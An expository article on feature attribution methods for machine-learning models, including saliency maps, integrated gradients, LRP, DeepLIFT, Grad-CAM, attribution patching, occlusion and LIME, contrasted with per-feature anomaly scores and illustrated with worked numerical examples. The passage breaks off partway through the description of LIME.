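# Feature attribution methods (saliency maps, LIME, SHAP) and per-feature anomaly scores

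## What feature attributions and per-feature anomaly scores measure

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the score a bank's model gives a loan application, by dividing the credit for it among the input variables, such as income, age and outstanding debt. The best-known examples are saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. An anomaly score is a single number for how unusual a whole input is compared with normal data, and a per-feature anomaly score measures the same thing for one input variable at a time. Anomaly scores come from an older tradition, industrial quality control, and don't need a predictive model.

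Feature attributions and per-feature anomaly scores are easy to confuse because both give one number per variable, and software tends to draw either set as a bar chart or a heat map. A variable can have a very high anomaly score without affecting the model's output, or drive the output while having an ordinary value.

### Notation, and local against global explanation

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as a pixel, a token (a word or part of one) or a column in a table. When a classifier returns one score per class, $f(x)$ is usually the score for one chosen class. An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

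Most methods compare $x$ with a baseline, a reference input $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the mean of the data, a draw from the training data, or an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Some methods average over a set of baselines, called a reference distribution. Most methods divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. If the $\phi_i$ add up to exactly that difference, the attribution satisfies completeness, also called efficiency or local accuracy.

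A feature attribution explains one output for one input, which makes it a local explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu. For one patient, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, and local explanations do not combine into one in any simple way. A feature can matter a great deal to the model in general but not at all for a particular patient, or the reverse. To connect the two kinds of explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues show the user a few representative predictions, each with its local explanation.

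Feature attribution also differs from training data attribution, which traces an output back to the examples the model learned from. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that a heat map over a zebra's stripes doesn't show which training images the model learned about stripes from, and that a list of influential training images doesn't show which parts of those images mattered.

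### Scoring how unusual a value is

The simplest per-feature anomaly score is the z-score. Take the mean $\mu_i$ of feature $i$ over some body of normal data, and its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how far values typically stray from the mean. Then

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

A value at the mean has a z-score of 0, and a value three standard deviations above the mean has a z-score of 3. More elaborate per-feature scores account for correlations between features, so a value that is ordinary on its own can score high if it is unusual given the other features.

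If a feature follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability that a single value has a z-score of 3 or more is 0.00135, according to *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a booklet for quality-control practitioners. The probability that at least one value reaches 3 rises to 0.053 among 40 such values and 0.126 among 100. The same arithmetic applies across features, so an input with 100 independent, normally distributed features has about a one in eight chance of showing at least one z-score of 3 or more even when nothing is wrong.

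The score also depends heavily on what counts as normal data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a hypothetical sample of twenty measurements, nineteen of them between 7.36 and 7.92 and one at 17.64. The z-score of 17.64 is about 59 when the mean and standard deviation are computed from the other nineteen. It drops to about 4.2 when 17.64 is included in the reference data, because that raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

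Engineers used this kind of reasoning long before machine learning. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924 and elaborated on it in a 1931 book, according to SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*. A control chart plots a measurement from a production process over time, with a centre line at the mean and limits usually three standard deviations to either side. IEEE's *Control charts* describes Shewhart's key insight as the distinction between common-cause variation, which is always present in a stable process, and special-cause variation, which has an identifiable, correctable source.

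A point beyond the limits is a reason to look for such a source, but it does not identify one. The limits are also set by convention. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calls the customary false-alarm rate of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number". The rate changes when the data are not normally distributed. For one skewed distribution of counts in the handbook, the probability of crossing the upper limit by chance is 0.009, compared with roughly 0.001 for a normal distribution.

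### A linear example

A hypothetical linear model uses the humidity of a pump room ($x_1$) and the temperature of the pump's bearing ($x_2$) to predict how much the bearing will wear over the coming year, in micrometres. The model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 5$, so humidity has no effect on its prediction. Today the room is very damp and the bearing is slightly warm.

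| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Today's value | z-score | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room humidity (%) | 40 | 5 | 70 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bearing temperature (°C) | 60 | 4 | 62 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The attributions in the last column take the mean of the data as the baseline. At the mean the model returns $0 \times 40 + 5 \times 60 = 300$, and today it returns $0 \times 70 + 5 \times 62 = 310$, so there are 10 micrometres to divide up. For any linear model the division is immediate, because the difference is already a sum with one term per feature:

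$$f(x) - f(\mu) = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \mu_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \phi_i = w_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, derive this formula for linear models with independent features, and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with having noted it before. A constant term $b$ in the model makes no difference to the $\phi_i$, since it cancels in the subtraction. (Lundberg and Lee print $b$ as the starting value to which one adds the attributions. For the total to come out at $f(x)$, the starting value has to be the output at the mean, $b + \sum_i w_i \mu_i$, which for the pump is 300.)

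Humidity, then, has an extreme anomaly score and an attribution of zero, while temperature has an unremarkable anomaly score and all of the credit. Yet both columns start from the same deviation, $x_i - \mu_i$, which is 30 points for humidity and 2 degrees for temperature. The z-score divides the deviation by the feature's usual spread, and the attribution multiplies it by the model's weight. Putting the two formulas together gives

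$$\phi_i = w_i \, \sigma_i \, z_i.$$

The output changes by $w_i \sigma_i$ when feature $i$ changes by one standard deviation. This product is 0 for humidity and 20 micrometres for temperature. If it had the same size for every feature, attributions and z-scores would rank the features identically. Otherwise the rankings can differ to any degree, because doubling a weight doubles only the attribution, and doubling the spread of the normal data around the same mean halves only the z-score. The attribution is also in micrometres of wear, while the z-score has no units.

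The pump example also shows the difference between local and global attributions. For a linear model, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the weights, here (0, 5), as the natural global attribution, and each weight times its feature's value, here (0, 310), as a natural local one. This local attribution is equivalent to using a baseline of zero instead of the mean, so temperature gets 310 instead of 10. A linear model's weights are the same for every input, so the global attribution describes the whole model. If the model also added a penalty when humidity passed 80 percent, humidity would matter globally, but its attribution today, at 70 percent against a mean of 40, would still be zero.

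### Beyond linear models

Unlike a linear model, a deep network has no list of feature weights that anyone can read. The main attribution methods began as different ways to make up for this.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear image classifier, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of a pixel. For a deep network, they replace the weights with the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes, measured at the image in question. The sizes of these rates, arranged as a picture, form a saliency map. They cite a similar technique that Baehrens and colleagues applied to another kind of classifier in 2010. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more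 heavily. The linear model's weights are the attribution.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule for evaluating what each player in a game stands to gain. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), it became a central solution concept for cooperative games. Under the rule, a player's value is the amount they add to the joint payoff when they join the game, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For the pump, the order doesn't matter, because learning the temperature adds 10 micrometres to the prediction whether or not the humidity is already known, so the rule gives (0, 10).

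### The model, the input and the world

Feature attributions are meant to show which features a model used, and per-feature anomaly scores are meant to show which features of an input are unusual. People also use these numbers to look for the cause of a real-world outcome, but neither is enough to identify that cause without further assumptions.

Suppose the bearing does wear out because damp corroded it. The humidity attribution of zero is still correct, because it describes $f$, and $f$ does not use humidity. Humidity, with its z-score of 6, happened to be the cause, but the score would have been the same if the damp had been harmless.

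Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with what the model was supposed to predict. An attribution that ranked the ID number first would correctly describe a model that relied on it, and would be useful because the correlation would vanish with new patients. The ID number itself need not be unusual, and it did not cause any illness. An unusual value is also not the same as a faulty one. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's sample of twenty, a wrong instrument setting spoiled four measurements. One was the 17.64, but the other three fell within the ordinary range, and no z-score would have picked them out.

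Attributions are plainly causal in one sense, which probably explains some of the confusion. Changing the bearing temperature in the pump model from 62 to 60 lowers the predicted wear by 10 micrometres. But nothing in $f$ guarantees that cooling the actual bearing by two degrees would reduce the wear by 10 micrometres, or at all. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect for this kind of reason. On their account, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

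### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can look right and still be wrong, even about what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for an attribution means what the model uses. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

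An engineer who walks into a dripping pump room may well find an attribution to humidity more convincing than (0, 10), but it would be plausible and unfaithful. The attribution that ranks a patient's ID number first is faithful but implausible, since no doctor would accept it as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

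Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

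Faithfulness is easy to check for the pump, because we can move each feature back to its mean and watch the output. For a deep network, nobody has an independent record of the reasoning to compare an attribution with. Z-scores don't have this problem, since they are simple arithmetic once the reference data are fixed, though people can still dispute whether those were the right data. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and any method will eventually be found to fail on some input. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space. There is still no agreed way to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that tests several kinds of explanation,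 still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

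## Saliency maps, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Each neuron in a deep network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. This function is often the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, and a single pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every feature. All the methods in this section use the backward pass or a modified version of it, so they need access to the network's internals.

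### Gradient maps

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which puts derivatives in place of a linear model's weights, rests on a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image $x$, the class score is approximately linear in any small change $\delta$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\, \delta_i.$$

A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, so Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each and keep the largest. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

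Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels. Their entry in a 2013 competition had an error rate of 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. The maps evidently contain information about where the object is, but that doesn't establish which pixels the network relied on.

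A derivative is a rate of change, not a share of the output, and taking absolute values discards its sign. Gradient × input deals with both problems by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the pump model this gives (0, 310), the attribution with a baseline of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that gradient × input always has this implicit baseline. For any other baseline $x'$, the factor $x_i$ becomes $x_i - x'_i$.

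### Saturation

The model $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ has one feature. Its output rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the whole increase is due to $x$ because the model has no other feature.

The example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which writes the function as a tiny network, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The paper proposes a requirement called sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this requirement wherever the model's output has flattened out.

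Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-feature version equivalent to $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the point (1, 1). Both derivatives are 0. Setting either feature to 0 on its own leaves the output at 1, so testing features one at a time fails too.

Gradient × input can also overstate a feature's contribution. Consider a single neuron $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, another of their examples. At $x = 10.01$ the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so the feature's attribution is 10.01. At $x = 9.99$ the attribution is 0, so a change of 0.02 in the input changes the attribution by 10.01.

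### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Draw a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and cut it into $m$ equal steps. In each step feature $i$ moves by $(x_i - x'_i)/m$, and the output changes by roughly the sum, over all features, of derivative times movement. Credit each feature with its own terms in these sums. As the steps shrink, feature $i$'s total becomes

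$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

For $\min(1, x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The slope there is 1 when $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 above it. The integral of the slope over $\alpha$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output.

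Completeness holds in general, and the proof is short. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point of the line, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into $\sum_i \phi_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side is $g(1) - g(0)$, so

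$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Kinks like the one at $x = 1$ don't cause a problem as long as the function is continuous and the line crosses them rather than running along them.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a finite sum, which takes one forward and one backward pass per step. Completeness means the attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can compare the two and add steps if they don't match. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of this difference, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. For $\min(1, x)$, taking the slope at the end of each step gives an attribution of 0.8 with ten steps and 0.98 with a hundred.

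Integrated gradients helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. They noticed that several atoms got identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. This happened because the architecture didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about their bonds.

Paths other than the straight line can divide the credit differently. For $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight line gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along it. If the path raises $x_1$ first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be raised, as the Shapley value does, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that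 always treats interchangeable features alike, but they concede that preferring one of these answers to the other is "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline, discussed in a later section, matters at least as much.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than integrated gradients and doesn't start from derivatives. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output $f(x)$ as relevance and distribute it backward through the network one layer at a time. The main constraint, called conservation, is that the relevances in each layer should add up to $f(x)$.

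Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$. Neuron $i$ in the layer below has output $a_i$ and contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum that $j$ computed, $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the bias. The basic rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions, and each lower neuron then adds up what it gets from above:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

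If $R_j = 6$, there is no bias, and two lower neurons contributed 4 and −1, then $z_j = 3$ and they get 8 and −2, which add up to 6. The trouble starts when contributions nearly cancel. With 4 and −3.9, $z_j$ is 0.1, and the same 6 units of relevance become 240 and −234. The epsilon rule tames this by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

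with $\text{sign}(0)$ counted as 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the two neurons get about 21.8 and −21.3. These add up to only 0.5, so most of the relevance has disappeared into the constant. Biases absorb relevance too. Conservation is therefore approximate unless the user redistributes what the biases and $\varepsilon$ take. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and they offer a further rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

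The procedure requires one forward pass and one modified backward pass. Bach and colleagues applied it to an aeroplane classifier that was not a neural network, and the heat maps suggested that the classifier treated blue sky as evidence for a plane.

On ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input, up to a scaling factor, as shown by earlier proofs that Shrikumar and colleagues cite. An active ReLU neuron outputs $z_j$, so dividing by $z_j$ cancels the output and leaves the same products of weights as the chain rule. The basic rule therefore also suffers from saturation. In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the inner neuron is off and the output bias receives all the relevance, which leaves $x$ with 0. The basic rule has no baseline, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with using one to avoid this problem.

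### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to assign credit in a single backward pass, as LRP does, but relative to an explicit baseline. The user runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records the change $\Delta t$ in the output of each neuron $t$. The contributions to $t$ from the neurons that feed it must add up to $\Delta t$, which is completeness applied to every neuron.

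DeepLIFT computes a multiplier for each connection, which is the contribution divided by the change from baseline that caused it. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function with one input, $y = g(z)$, the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta z$, the average slope between baseline and input. Multipliers combine along paths through the network in the same way as derivatives, so one backward pass is enough.

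For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 2 moves the inner sum from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's average slope is $\tfrac{-1}{-2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the total multiplier is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The jump in the other example disappears as well. For $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.01$, the feature's attribution is exactly 0.01.

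The average slope of each step does not in general multiply out to the average slope of the whole, however, and this makes the result depend on how someone wrote the function down. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

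At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it uses only derivatives of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and conclude that DeepLIFT and LRP lack it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats that conclusion. Whether LRP lacks the property depends on the rule used. The basic rule gives (3, −1) for both networks because it coincides with gradient × input, but these attributions sum to 2, while the output is 1.

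How much this matters depends on the network's bias terms. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input. Gradient × input, basic LRP, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients then all return the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey note that even with biases, DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients when the step from baseline to input is small.

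### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, compute a stack of small images in each layer. Each of these is a channel, and it shows where in the photograph some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer, on the grounds that its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The first step averages the gradient over each channel to get one weight per channel, and the second adds up the channels with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

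$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. Its map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. The map does not satisfy completeness, and it leaves out evidence against the class by design.

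Grad-CAM separates classes well. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals at every ReLU, produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps also located objects better than boxes drawn from gradient maps, with an error of 56.5 percent against 61.1 percent on the same network.

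Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. To reduce this, Smilkov and colleagues proposed in *SmoothGrad* (2017) adding different random noise to each of $n$ copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each copy, and averaging the maps. The same method works with integrated gradients and other gradient methods. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the recommended standard deviation of the noise as 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. Each copy requires a forward and a backward pass.

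Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood does little to correct for saturation. If the feature in $\min(1, x)$ ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, only about 0.6 percent of the noisy copies of $x = 2$ fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006. Half of the copies land above 2, outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of new noise in SmoothGrad's maps.

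| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Result for $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 0 | Only in special cases |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | 1 | Yes, up to numerical error |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 1, altered | 0 | No, biases absorb a part |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | 1, altered | 1 | Yes |
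| Grad-CAM | 1 | Part of 1 | Needs a convolutional layer | No |
| SmoothGrad | 1 per copy | 1 per copy | 0.006 | No |

### From pixels to tokens

A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers. The methods above give an attribution to each entry of that vector, and summing these gives one attribution per token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017, using integrated gradients on a network that classified questions by the type of answer required. They found that the network had learned sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also a spurious one, the name "charles", which it associated with yes-or-no questions.

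LRP needs new rules for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In the attention step, a transformer computes a set of weights for each token over other tokens and takes the weighted average of their vectors. The weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Both the weights and the vectors they multiply depend on the input, whereas LRP's original rule assumes fixed weights.

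*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), it divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors and treats the softmax much as gradient × input would. For a product $ab$, gradient × input gives $ab$ to each factor, a total of $2ab$, so halving each share restores conservation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes a similar scheme for models that read both text and images. In it, relevance passes unchanged through normalisation layers, which rescale a token's vector.

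AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, according to the paper's abstract. It can be run as gradient × input with altered derivatives, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does for forecasting models. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. A successor, DynamicLRP, applies its rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of to whole layers. According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), it works backward through the record of operations that the software already keeps for computing gradients, so a new architecture doesn't need new layer rules.

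The equal split makes relevance depend again on how the function is written. If a product of three factors is computed as $a \times (bc)$, then $a$ gets half of the relevance, and $b$ and $c$ get a quarter each. If it is computed as $(ab) \times c$, then $c$ gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines another weakness, the gap between LRP's relevances and the effect of removing one token at a time.

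### Attribution patching

Researchers also want to know which internal parts of a language model produce an output. They often study attention heads, the small attention computations that run in parallel in each layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early study, used LRP to do this by stopping the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the tokens.

The standard test today is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as in one name. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's output $a$ with its output $a'$ from the second prompt, and measures the change in a score $M$, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each component and pair of prompts, which is too much computation for a large model.

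Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects from one backward pass:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input with an internal component as the input and its value on the other prompt as the baseline. It has the same weakness. If the score were $\min(1, a)$, with $a = 2$ and $a' = 0$, the estimate would be 0, but the true effect would be −1.

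### Where the linear approximation fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the linear estimate's error on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The largest part of this error is usually the next term of the Taylor series, $\tfrac{1}{2} \delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They found that this curvature arises mostly downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with it (0.04), and using that local curvature to correct the estimates made them far worse.

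They therefore compute the downstream term directly, which takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass, or split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the fact task is to recall a fact.

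| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for GPT-2 and Llama on the name task. On Pythia, the patch is too large for a single Taylor step, which overshoots and doubles the error. On the fact task the correction barely helps, which is hard to explain if curvature is the main problem. By the completeness proof above, integrating the gradient from $a$ to $a'$ must recover the true effect of a patch once there are enough steps. But when Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients on Pythia's name task, the error was 17.3 percent with ten steps and about 18.5 percent with 35. Some of the reported error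 probably comes from something other than the linear approximation.

Attribution patching can badly misestimate the effects of individual components even when its overall ranking is good. One GPT-2 head that responds to repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so low that a researcher might leave it out of an explanation of how the model does the task. The correction raises it to 12th.

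Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate, and treating a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64 percent of its warnings were false alarms. The second-order term does not help where a function is flat, because the curvature is zero there too. For $\min(1, a)$, the one-step correction still gives 0, while five steps give −0.8.

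*RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's altered backward pass. On the name task, its estimates correlated more closely with activation patching than the plain gradient's did, especially for the outputs of the layers that process each token separately and for the running total that all layers add to. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang and Wang, joined by Minxing Zheng, measure a small sample of the effects exactly with activation patching, learn from it where attribution patching errs systematically, and adjust the remaining estimates. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error on the test prompts.

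## Occlusion and LIME

Gradient methods don't work when a company lets outsiders query its model without showing them the internals, or when a model is built from decision trees, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Occlusion and LIME work in both cases because they only require running the model on altered copies of the input and comparing the outputs.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether an image classifier really locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with part $S$ covered, the attribution of that part is

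$$\phi_S = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

Occlusion takes one forward pass for each position covered. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel. The output evidently does not always depend on a strongly active internal feature.

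Zhou and colleagues used patches of random pixels instead of grey ones in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Either filler makes the image unrealistic, a problem that a later section covers.

Occlusion measures actual changes in the output, so it doesn't rely on a linear approximation. Its weakness is that it removes one part at a time, so it gives too little credit to features that can substitute for each other and too much to features that only have an effect together. In the earlier saturation example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), covering a feature means setting it to 0. Covering either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, even though covering both would lower the output to 0. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the same point, covering either feature lowers the output to 0, so each gets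 a score of 1 and the total is twice the actual change.

### The LIME algorithm

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, switches off many parts at once and uses regression to separate their effects. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues published works as follows:

1. Split the input into $m$ parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
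2. Draw a random mask $z$ of $m$ zeros and ones, and build the altered input $h(z)$ by deleting each word, or greying out each superpixel, whose entry is 0.
3. Run the model on $h(z)$.
4. Give the result a weight $\pi(z)$ that is larger the closer $h(z)$ is to the original input $x$.
5. After $N$ such draws, fit a linear surrogate model $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$ with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients $w_j$.
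6. Use the coefficients as the attribution.

Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

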